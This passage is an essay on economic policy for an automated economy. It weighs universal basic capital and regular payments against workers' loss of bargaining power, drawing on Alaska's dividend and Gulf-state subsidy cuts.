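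Universal basic capital deals with ownership directly by giving everyone a stake in companies or machines. Growiec and colleagues warn that it works only if people can't sell their stakes, because otherwise the poor would sell to the rich. But people who couldn't sell would have an income from capital without the freedom that owning it usually brings, and they would have no say in how a company treated its workers unless the stakes carried votes.

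A regular payment gives workers some bargaining power, because they can refuse a bad job and still buy food. That helps only while employers need them. A dockworkers' union can shut down a port because the port can't run without its members. If the cranes ran themselves, the union would lose that power, and a payment wouldn't replace it.

People living on a payment from machines would depend on whoever controlled it. Alaska's politicians cut even a popular dividend when oil revenue fell. In the Gulf states, which long gave many citizens comfortable government jobs, rulers reduced subsidies after oil prices fell in the 2010s, and Chan and colleagues report that the authorities often answered protests with repression. People living on such a payment could still vote and protest, but they could not withhold their labour, as workers can when a government or an employer treats them badly.
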